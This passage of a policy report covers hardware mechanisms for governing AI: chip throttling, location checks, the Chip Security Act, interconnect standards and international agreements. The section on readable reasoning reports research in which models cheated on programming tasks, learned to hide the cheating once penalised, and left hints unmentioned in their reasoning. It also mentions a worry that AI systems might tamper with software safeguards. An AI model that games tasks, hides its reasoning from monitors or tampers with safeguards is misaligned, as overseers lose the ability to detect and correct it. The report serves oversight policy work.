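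The comparison is simple only if the same program always gives the same numbers, and on accelerators it often doesn't, because the order of additions affects the rounding. In the BF16 format, the next number after 256 is 258. A chip that adds 1 to 256 and then adds another 1 gets 256 both times. If it adds the two ones first, it gets 258.

In a dense model, programmers can fix the order of additions with a moderate loss of speed. The problem is worse in a mixture of experts, where a tiny difference can send a token to another expert and change all the calculations that follow. Models that skip calculations depending on their input have a similar problem, and a chip that computes with analogue signals can't repeat its results exactly. Inspectors could accept small differences, but a dishonest developer could then use that tolerance to hide something. Replay checks therefore make irregular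 computation more expensive, though not prohibitively so, since DeepSeek made V4's training reproducible for its own purposes.

### Slowing a chip by degrees

Most of these limits are either on or off. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) describes circuits that would let an operator slow a chip by degrees while it is running. Ma and Forzani put the controls where no program can reach them because they worry that AI systems with broad access to the computers they run on might tamper with software safeguards.

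They tested the idea on a simulated NVIDIA A100, using matrix multiplications of the sizes found in models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. Their most effective controls act on the cache, which is fast on-chip memory that holds recently used data from the HBM, and on the smaller memory inside each processor block. The table shows how much speed the chip lost at the strongest setting, which cut a resource to one-eighth or made a delay eight times as long.

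| Control | Loss when reading a prompt | Loss when generating text |
|---|---|---|
| Cache size | 80% | 3% |
| Cache delay | 3% | 80% |
| Rate at which the cache returns data | 66% | 19% |
| Access to memory in the processor blocks | 63% | 17% |

The pattern fits the roofline rule. When a chip with a smaller cache reads a prompt, it has to repeatedly fetch reused data from the HBM. Generation is already limited by memory, so any extra memory delay slows it further.

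Each control would need at most about 10,700 extra one-bit storage cells, a negligible amount on a chip with 54 billion transistors. The slowest control took about 80,000 clock cycles to have its full effect, or 57 microseconds at the A100's usual speed. (The paper gives this as 50 milliseconds, apparently a slip.) But no one has built the circuits, and Ma and Forzani don't settle how the system would recognise dangerous behaviour. They suggest either a detector on the chip, which would need much better methods for interpreting models, or a signed command from outside.

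The controls described as selective target a pattern of memory use. A Transformer and a Mamba-2 model both read their weights once for every token they generate, so a longer cache delay would probably slow both. Text diffusion models, which revise many tokens in each pass, might slow down less. Scientific programs with similar matrix products would also slow down.

### How ready the mechanisms are

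Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed 20 mechanisms and rated each on a four-point scale, choosing the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering work but no basic research. The review does not include Ma and Forzani's design.

| Mechanism | Readiness | What it makes more expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Location check in software | Near-term | No particular architecture |
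| Operation meter | Needs research and development | Dense models |
| Guarantee processor | Needs research and development | Depends on the rules; perhaps heavy data exchange |
| Embedded off-switch | Needs research and development | Depends on the licence conditions |
| Replay of training | Needs research and development | Irregular computation |
| Fixed groups enforced by the chip | Speculative | Models with many weights, especially mixtures of experts |
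| Throttling | Simulation only | Reading or generation, as the operator chooses |

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop operation meters, and that it would take another four years before enough of the world's chips had them. If work had started when the review appeared in April 2026, meters would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari warns that advanced chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated in a few firms by then, in which case buyers could turn to suppliers that leave the meters out.

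Current mechanisms can monitor a cooperative data centre. Software that examines power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures. Nobody has systematically tested it against attempts to disguise training. It distinguishes training from other computing but does not tell architectures apart.

### The Chip Security Act

Only the location check is close to becoming law in the United States. Eight members of the House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China (Reuters, 2025). According to Reuters, the original plan of one sponsor, Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, would also have prevented unlicensed chips from starting up.

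The bill leaves the choice of method largely to the Commerce Department. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, and periodic inspections of the buyer's site would be enough, according to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman, a blogger who supports the bill and says she has no legal training, compares its deadlines with those of the 2025 draft:

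| Requirement | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year |
| Exporters must report diversion or tampering | 180 days | One year |
| Officials assess stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Officials require stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if they find them appropriate | Optional, up to two years after the assessment |

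If the bill became law in December 2026 with these deadlines, a stronger mechanism might not be required until the end of 2030. Rehman also objects that inspections work only if they are unannounced, since a buyer who knows the date can move equipment beforehand.

According to Eastland, congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to add the act to the same pending defence bill as the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, with minimal changes to all three.

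### The dispute over feasibility

A location check can use a signal's travel time. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 2 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometres away. The chip's owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but not nearer. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

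In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says NVIDIA's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays his interview with MIT Technology Review, reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, cites working prototypes on H100s and an earlier NVIDIA statement that software checks were "technically feasible to develop". Trade associations replied that the technology first needed testing on a global scale. The Fund calls this a catch-22 because only deployment could provide such a test.

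NVIDIA then undercut the industry's case. On 30 November, days before its chief executive appeared before the Senate, the company announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI accelerators, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an open-source program on the customer's servers reads data about the GPUs and sends it to NVIDIA. On Blackwell and newer chips, it also provides attestation, a signed statement that the hardware is genuine and correctly configured.

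The tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, and NVIDIA also planned physical inspections. But TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no penalties for customers who refuse, and NVIDIA gave no starting date. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. This is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not Hong Kong from neighboring Shenzhen.

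A rough location check seems feasible on the evidence, but it might not stop a determined smuggler, and it can't identify who is renting a chip. It also has no effect on architecture, because a chip in an approved building can run any model. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs. The licence could in principle set conditions on what the chips run, but it would also make China's complaint that American chips contain hidden controls more credible.

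### Readable text or hidden states

If a government wanted to favour a kind of model for safety reasons, the best current candidate would be one that reasons in readable text. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people or other programs can check those steps. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI tested this kind of checking on a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. A monitor with access to the model's reasoning caught 95 per cent of the cheating, while one with access only to its actions and answers caught 60 per cent. That July, Tomek Korbak and about 40 co-authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked developers to consider this advantage when they choose an architecture.

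The Transformer's structure gives some reason to expect the text to matter. Information moves up through the layers and on to later tokens, but it returns to the first layer only as a written token. Reasoning with more consecutive steps than the model has layers must therefore pass through the text at some point.

Other designs remove this bottleneck. In 2024 researchers at Meta trained a model called Coconut that can skip writing a token and instead feed the output of its last layer back in as the next input. That output can hold far more information than a token. In DeepSeek-V3, for example, a token from the vocabulary of about 129,000 carries at most 17 bits, while the last layer's output of 7,168 16-bit numbers holds 114,688 bits. In February 2025 a group led by Jonas Geiping published a model with 3.5 billion weights that runs the same block of layers repeatedly before it writes each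 token. If such methods prove better, developers will have a commercial reason to give up readable reasoning.

### Whether a chip could tell them apart

Models that reason in text and models that reason in hidden states spend nearly all their time on the same matrix products. The clearest difference comes at the end of each step. To write a token, DeepSeek-V3 multiplies its final 7,168 numbers by a matrix with a column for every token in the vocabulary. This takes about 1.9 billion of the roughly 74 billion calculations the model needs per token, or 2.5 per cent. A model that reasoned in hidden states could skip this multiplication.

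A meter might detect a 2.5 per cent gap in an honest developer's records, but a developer who wanted to hide the gap could perform the multiplication and ignore the result. The throttling circuits would do no better, because both models read their weights in the same way.

A rule against recurrence would ban many efficient hybrids that write out their reasoning as readably as any Transformer. Mamba-2 layers, for example, pass a state from one token to the next, but theorists have shown that simple updates of this kind allow little more step-by-step reasoning per token than attention does.

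Existing hardware already puts some hidden reasoning at a disadvantage. Coconut can't process all the steps of a training example at once, because each input depends on the previous output. The same problem made older recurrent networks slow to train. But developers now also train reasoning models by having them generate long answers and rewarding the good ones. That stage runs one token at a time anyway, so the disadvantage largely disappears. Geiping's model avoids most of the problem because it can repeat its layers for all the tokens at once.

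A more reliable check would examine the program instead of the arithmetic. An auditor would first approve software that passes only written tokens from one step to the next and records them. When the chip loaded the software, it would compute and sign a short fingerprint of the code, which the auditor would compare with the fingerprint of the approved version. NVIDIA's H100 can already sign such statements. But Ansari notes that the chip's protected mode didn't yet work for jobs spread over many GPUs, which is how most large models run, although NVIDIA had indicated that later products would support this.

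Attestation uses hardware to check compliance with a software standard. Every change to the code alters its fingerprint, so auditors would have to approve each new version, and developers update serving software constantly. The approval process could delay new architectures, including harmless ones.

A government could then reward compliance, for example by setting a low limit on operations for ordinary licences and a much higher one for models that the chip had attested as reasoning only in text. Unlike the export controls, this would act directly on the architecture, and developers would still be free to choose their own layers, experts and number formats.

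### No architecture is known to be safe

This plan is weak because a model's readable reasoning doesn't always show how it reached its answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. The OpenAI team found that if they penalised a model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. An attested program would accurately record this misleading text.

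Supporters can reply that a partial view of a model's reasoning is better than none, and the 95 per cent detection rate is good evidence that readable text helps with monitoring today's models under favourable conditions. That rate doesn't show that a Transformer that writes out its steps is safe, or that a model with hidden reasoning is dangerous. Researchers may also find better ways to interpret hidden states, which would weaken the case for relying on text.

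Petrie and colleagues are cautious about this part of their proposal. They say that checking architectures and training methods would become useful if research showed which ones were much less risky, but that knowing whether a developer used reinforcement learning, for example, is not very informative at present. A government that acted sooner could at least put its preference into licence terms or firmware, which it can change within months. A preference built into the circuits would remain until developers replaced their chips, even if later research contradicted it.

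## The costs and politics of agreeing on common hardware

A hardware standard that favored one kind of model would steer the field only if most chipmakers adopted it. Since 2023, chipmakers have been trying to agree on a less contentious standard for the links between accelerators. NVIDIA kept its own link, NVLink, closed to rival accelerators, so their makers had to develop their own, and customers could not easily mix suppliers.

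### What UALink and Ultra Ethernet specify

In May 2024 AMD, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, HPE, Intel, Meta and Microsoft announced UALink, a common link for accelerators that work together as one system. The UALink Consortium (2025) had more than 85 members when it released version 1.0 in April 2025, and Alibaba, Apple and Amazon Web Services had joined its board. Broadcom was not on the board and published a competing specification that uses Ethernet, the standard technology of office and data-centre networks.

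UALink lets one accelerator read or change another's memory with a simple instruction instead of composing a message. APNIC Blog's *Scale up fabrics* (2025) describes a design with four layers. When a chip writes to another chip's memory, they work as follows:

1. The protocol layer turns the instruction into a request that contains the memory address.
2. The transaction layer packs requests into units of 64 bytes.
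3. The data link layer collects these units into blocks of 640 bytes and resends any block that arrives damaged.
4. The physical layer sends the blocks over the wires, using electrical signals close to Ethernet's.

UALink also supports atomic operations, in which a chip reads, changes and rewrites a number without interruption. If two chips each add 1 to a total of 5, atomic operations ensure that the result is 7. With ordinary reads and writes, both chips may read 5 and write 6.

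UALink 1.0 allows up to 1,024 accelerators in one group. Each lane carries 200 gigabits, or 25 GB, per second in each direction. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA NVLink Fusion* gives the NVLink speed of a Blackwell GPU as 900 GB per second in each direction, so a chip would need 36 UALink lanes to match it.

ABI Research's *UALink versus NVLink* explains that UALink connects the chips inside a system, while Ultra Ethernet covers the longer distances between systems. AMD, Broadcom, Cisco, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and several other companies founded the Ultra Ethernet Consortium in 2023 and published version 1.0 of the standard in June 2025. They designed it for networks with up to a million connected devices.

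An ordinary Ethernet network usually sends all the packets of one transfer along the same path, so two large transfers can block each other while other paths sit idle. Ultra Ethernet spreads the packets over many paths and lets them arrive in any order. If a packet is lost, the sender resends only that packet, whereas many older network cards also resend everything sent after it.

### What had shipped by December 2026

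Ultra Ethernet has reached products more smoothly than UALink. AMD's Helios, a rack of 72 accelerators, uses 800-gigabit network cards that comply with the standard. Broadcom also sells a card, which UDN's *AMD Helios 啟動量產 智邦、貿聯、台燿迎新商機* (2026) lists as an alternative for the same rack.

Helios was also supposed to be the first large system with UALink. But Tom's Hardware's *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects* (2026) reports that the first racks send UALink's instructions through Ethernet switches, probably because native UALink switches were not ready. The switches come from Broadcom, which had backed Ethernet all along. This arrangement may add delay, which matters most when all 72 accelerators train one model together. UALink over Ethernet also isn't an open standard. Mynavi News' *Instinct MI455Xを束ねるラックスケールAI基盤「AMD Helios」を読み解く*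 (2026) reports that nobody had published a specification for it, so AMD had to develop its own version. Helios does use native UALink between each accelerator and its network card.

AMD said in July 2026 that it had Helios in production and planned to start shipping it that quarter, according to TelecomTV's *AMD ups the AI infrastructure ante* (2026). HPE was still preparing to ship its version in early December, according to EconoTimes' *HPE Among First to Ship AMD Helios Racks Globally With Juniper Networking* (2026).

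Native UALink suffered a serious setback that same week, when Marvell stopped developing the custom UALink switches it had offered large cloud companies in 2025. It did so because its main customers had chosen Ethernet. "Ethernet always wins," its chief executive told investors. Tom's Hardware expects Astera Labs to be the only prominent independent maker of native UALink switches (*UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches*, 2026).

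| Link | Who controls it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra Ethernet 1.0 | Consortium | Network cards from AMD and Broadcom |
| Native UALink | Consortium | No large rack built around its switches |
| UALink over Ethernet | AMD, in the version Helios uses | Helios in production |
| NVLink | NVIDIA | In wide use; open to selected makers of other accelerators since 2025 |

UALink took 11 months to go from announcement to version 1.0. Twenty months after that, the consortium had released a second version, but customers still lacked a native switch for their largest systems.

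### Why rivals share links but not chips

A switch is expensive to develop, and a switch that works with only one company's accelerators has few possible buyers. Upscale AI, an American start-up, has raised about $500 million to develop a switch chip and the systems around it, according to ServerNews' *Upscale AI представил архитектуру Token Fabric для ИИ-фабрик*. The chip, planned for full release in early 2027, supports UALink, UALink over Ethernet and ESUN, a newer Ethernet standard for links inside a system, so Upscale can sell it to customers who choose any of the three.

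Large buyers benefit from a common link because it lets them threaten to change suppliers. Chip designers can accept one because they can still compete on what distinguishes their products. UALink's specification does not prescribe matrix units, memory or number formats, and a company can follow it without revealing how its accelerator works.

The same economics explain why UALink lost ground. Ethernet switches already had many customers, several manufacturers and a large supply of compatible cables and software. In October 2025, the Open Compute Project began work on ESUN with support from NVIDIA and from AMD, Broadcom, Marvell, Meta and Microsoft, which were also involved in UALink. ESUN standardises how Ethernet moves data between accelerators but leaves each chipmaker to decide which instructions the chips exchange, so the companies have moved towards a narrower agreement.

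The links do follow current model designs to some extent. Converge Digest's *UALink 2.0 Adds In-Network Compute, Chiplet Support, and 200G Performance* (2026) describes a feature that lets the network do calculations, such as adding up partial results from different chips. In the earlier example, each of eight GPUs held 59 megabytes of partial results and had to send about 103 megabytes. If the switch did the addition, each would send only 59. Astera Labs' latest switch has a function to speed up the exchanges in mixture-of-experts models, according to Futurum Group's *Astera Labs’ Scorpio Switch Family Adds Hardware Engines* (2026). These features make popular designs more efficient, but they don't prevent developers from using others.

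### NVIDIA's answer

In May 2025, a month after UALink 1.0 appeared, NVIDIA announced NVLink Fusion, which opens NVLink to selected partners. A company can connect its own general-purpose processor to NVIDIA's GPUs, or use NVLink to connect its own accelerators and combine them with NVIDIA's processors. Hardwareluxx points out that NVIDIA supplies part of the system in either case.

The offer has divided UALink's supporters. Intel and Astera Labs, both on UALink's board, became NVLink Fusion partners, and AWS said in December 2025 that its Trainium4 accelerator would support NVLink. In 2026 NVIDIA invested $3.5 billion in the chip designer MediaTek, which will use NVLink Fusion in custom accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia pours $3.5 billion into MediaTek*. Chip designers that join NVLink Fusion get a link that already works in large systems, but they become more dependent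 on a competitor.

NVLink Fusion may still help unusual chips reach customers. The South Korean company Rebellions plans to connect its R200 accelerators with it, and the first systems are due in 2028. NVIDIA's GPUs will process the prompts and the R200s will generate the replies. Rebellions therefore needs a chip that does only one of the two jobs well, and doesn't have to develop a whole rack. This lowers a barrier for new chips, though the planned systems are for ordinary large language models, including mixtures of experts.

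### The price of a new chip

A standard that went beyond links would require companies to redesign their accelerators. The consultancy International Business Strategies has estimated the full cost of designing an advanced chip, including software and testing, at about $106 million for a 16-nanometre process and $542 million for a 5-nanometre one. Both figures are above the $30–80 million that Hooker gave in 2020, but they are for complex products designed almost from scratch, and a company that reuses earlier work can spend much less.

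A large supplier can bear this cost more easily. If it sells 5 million chips, a design cost of $542 million adds $108 to each. For a start-up that sells 100,000, it adds $5,420. Manufacturing errors can also add months to the usual two or three years of design. A standard that forced every company to redesign at once would therefore hurt small suppliers most, even if the same rules applied to every company.

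The industry would also lose heavily if the standard favoured the wrong architecture. Suppose a specialised chip does 20 per cent more work than a general accelerator on the architecture it favours, but only half as much on any other. If p is the probability that the favoured architecture remains the best choice, the specialised chip does more work on average only if

1.2p + 0.5(1 − p) > 1

which requires p to be above 71 per cent. When one company loses such a bet, customers can buy from another. If a standard makes all companies place the same bet, customers have nowhere else to go. Suppose accelerators account for half of the $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026. Chips that ran at half speed would then waste about $180 billion of one year's spending.

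### Two decades of CUDA

Software is an obstacle even when a rival chip is fast enough. NVIDIA has been developing CUDA for almost 20 years, and by early 2025 it counted 5.9 million developers who used CUDA and its other tools. It had also spent more than $58 billion on hardware and software research and development since its founding. Companies have accumulated their own CUDA programs and staff who know how to improve them.

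An earlier open standard, OpenCL, did not overcome this advantage. The Khronos Group published it in 2008 so that the same program could run on chips from different manufacturers, and NVIDIA supported it. But programmers still had to tune their code for each chip, and NVIDIA gave its newest features to CUDA first. Some manufacturers never implemented the later versions, so in 2020 Khronos made most of the features added since 2011 optional.

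CUDA is probably less of an obstacle now than it was then. Most developers write their models in frameworks such as PyTorch, which also runs on AMD's and Google's chips, and AI can do some of the remaining work. O'Donnell reports in *AMD's Helios rack is finally shipping* that an Anthropic engineer left Claude, the company's AI model, to adapt and tune software for an AMD chip over a weekend. On Monday the software worked and was still getting faster. Anthropic told this story at an AMD event, so it may be an unusually successful case. If such work becomes routine, developers will have less reason to stay with NVIDIA and less need for a common standard to help them switch.

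### How fast new chips replace old ones

Even a perfect standard would apply only to new chips, and owners keep accelerators for years. Alphabet and Microsoft spread the cost of their servers over six years, Meta over five and a half, and Amazon over five for some equipment. Google said in 2025 that TPUs seven or eight years old were still fully in use. Tom's Hardware notes in its report on Helios that large buyers rarely upgrade installed hardware. The first Helios racks will therefore probably keep their Ethernet switches.

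A simple calculation shows how quickly a standard could spread. Assume that the world's installed AI computing power doubles every year, that every new chip complies from the first day, and that nobody retires or modifies an old one. Starting from 100 units of computing power, the total reaches 200 after one year, 400 after two and 800 after three. The old chips still provide 100 units, so the share that complies is 50, 75 and then 87.5 per cent. If computing power grows by a factor of g each year, the share after t years is

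1 − 1/g^t

| Growth of installed computing power | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% a year | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| 50% a year | 33% | 56% | 70% |
| 20% a year | 17% | 31% | 42% |
| 20% a year, and owners replace a fifth of the remaining old computing power each year | 33% | 56% | 70% |

Growth has recently been at the fast end. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power of NVIDIA's installed chips was growing 2.3-fold a year, which would bring compliance to 92 per cent in three years. But those three years begin only when compliant chips go on sale. If designing the chips took three years and computing power doubled annually, the stock of old chips would be eight times as large by the time sales began. Compliance would reach 88 per cent six years after the decision.

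The old chips that make up the remaining 12 per cent would be a serious gap if a government wanted to prevent a dangerous training run, because they would still provide as much computing power as the whole world had when the rule began. They would matter less if the goal were to make one architecture cheaper, since most developers would design for the majority of chips.

### What competitors may agree on

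Competition law allows rivals to agree on a common plug, but agreements to keep particular products off the market may break it. The leading American case concerned plastic pipes for electrical wires. In 1980, makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join a standards association and vote against a proposal to approve plastic ones, which failed by 394 votes to 390. In 1988, the Supreme Court ruled that the association's procedures did not protect the steel companies from liability. The plastic manufacturer kept its award of $3.8 million, which was tripled under antitrust law.

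The European Commission's 2023 guidelines say that a standards agreement normally complies with competition law if any interested company can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow the standard, and outsiders can use it on fair terms. UALink and Ultra Ethernet meet these conditions fairly well. If chipmakers agreed not to support recurrent models, they would limit what customers could buy, and they would probably need a law to protect them even if their motive was safety.

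Open procedures don't prevent large companies from dominating. A company that can afford engineers in every committee has a better chance of keeping the standard close to its existing products. Twelve companies sat on UALink's board in April 2025, when the consortium had more than 85 members. NVIDIA supports ESUN and has invested in Upscale AI, so it has some influence over the alternatives to its own link. That influence may be harmless, since NVIDIA sells Ethernet equipment itself, and there is no good evidence that it has held the work back.

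Patents create another risk. In the 1990s the memory designer Rambus sat on a committee of JEDEC, the body that now sets the standard for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), while preparing patents on technology the committee was discussing. Rambus later demanded payment from manufacturers that followed the committee's standard. American regulators ruled against Rambus in 2006, but a court overturned their decision two years later. To limit this risk, standards bodies usually require members to license essential patents on reasonable terms.

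### Trade rules

A government that made a hardware standard compulsory would also have to consider the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. Under the agreement, technical rules must not restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate purpose, such as safety or national security. Under the agreement, governments should also use international standards where suitable ones exist and, where appropriate, specify how a product performs rather than how it is designed. A rule requiring chips to report their location would therefore be easier to defend than one requiring circuits for a particular architecture.

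In 2003, China announced that wireless equipment would have to use a Chinese security standard, WAPI. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with a small group of Chinese companies that held the encryption method. The United States objected that the rule was a trade barrier, and China postponed it indefinitely in April 2004.

The agreement would be a weaker restraint today. It does not cover what government bodies specify for their own purchases, so it does not restrict rules such as the US Air Force's processor standard. Governments can also invoke national security, and the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments.

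### The dispute over the H20

Distrust between states is harder to manage than trade law. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after NVIDIA said Washington would let it resume H20 sales to China, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to report their location, as the Chip Security Act would require. It also said that, according to American experts, NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

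NVIDIA denied that its chips had any hidden means of remote access or control. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer reply titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that a built-in off-switch would create a weakness that hackers could exploit, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He accepted software for monitoring or locating equipment as long as the owner knew about it and controlled it.

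The regulator published no technical evidence, and NVIDIA had a strong commercial reason not to hide such a function, because discovery would have endangered its sales everywhere. But NVIDIA could not prove that a chip with 80 billion transistors contained nothing hidden. Within two weeks, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. The officials had another motive, since fewer H20 purchases left more room for Chinese chips.

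An American bill that Congress had not passed was enough to make existing chips suspect. NVIDIA's position has since become harder to defend because its Fleet Intelligence software is no longer entirely optional. The software is open for inspection, but NVIDIA has said it will require foreign companies that rent out accelerators to use it.

### Whether Washington and Beijing could agree

An effective agreement would need only a few countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 per cent, so two governments could cover about 90 per cent of it. By comparison, the allied controls on chipmaking equipment needed the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to agree.

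The American and Chinese governments also have something to gain. Each fears hidden functions in the other's chips, and neither wants criminals or terrorists to use powerful AI. Rivals have reached similar agreements before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and to let inspectors check. The main difficulty is that the United States has more computing power than China. China would probably see a limit on new chips as a way to preserve that lead, while the United States would have little reason to give it up without reliable checks.

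Researchers and governments have suggested several institutions:

| Proposal | Model | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Agency (Haydn Belfield) | International Atomic Energy Agency | Oversee and inspect advanced AI |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Limit the spread of chips without safeguards |
| Conditional AI safety treaty (Rebecca Scholefield and colleagues) | Network of national AI safety institutes | Audit large models and pause development if the risk is too high |
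| Compute Pause Button (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Nuclear, chemical-weapons and export-control regimes | Stop training runs above a limit |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (Chinese government, 2025) | New body, with headquarters proposed for Shanghai | Coordinate AI development and rules |

Ansari objects that most verification proposals depend on mechanisms that aren't yet good enough, such as tamper-proof meters. Al Ramiah and colleagues say they do not assume the political will exists. Belfield also proposes an American-led partnership of allies to develop advanced AI, which would make it harder to persuade China that the other institutions were neutral.

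An agreement between two powers would also affect countries that had no part in it. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, favours an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and hardware safeguards that would let poorer countries keep using openly released models. He cites a finding that only 30 countries had public cloud centres with GPUs. The others could hardly check whether the rules treated them fairly, and would have little reason to help enforce rules that only restricted them.

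The most practical agreement would probably specify what a chip has to prove and let each country build its own chips. Neither side would then have to trust the other's processors in its data centres, although inspectors would still have to trust what the chips reported. Nuclear experts faced the same problem in 1996, when the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began to develop instruments that could confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the weapon's design. They had working prototypes by the time the project ended in 2002, but neither government put its plutonium under the system. Those experts knew they were looking for plutonium, but a rule about AI architectures would also require Washington and Beijing to agree on which architectures are dangerous.
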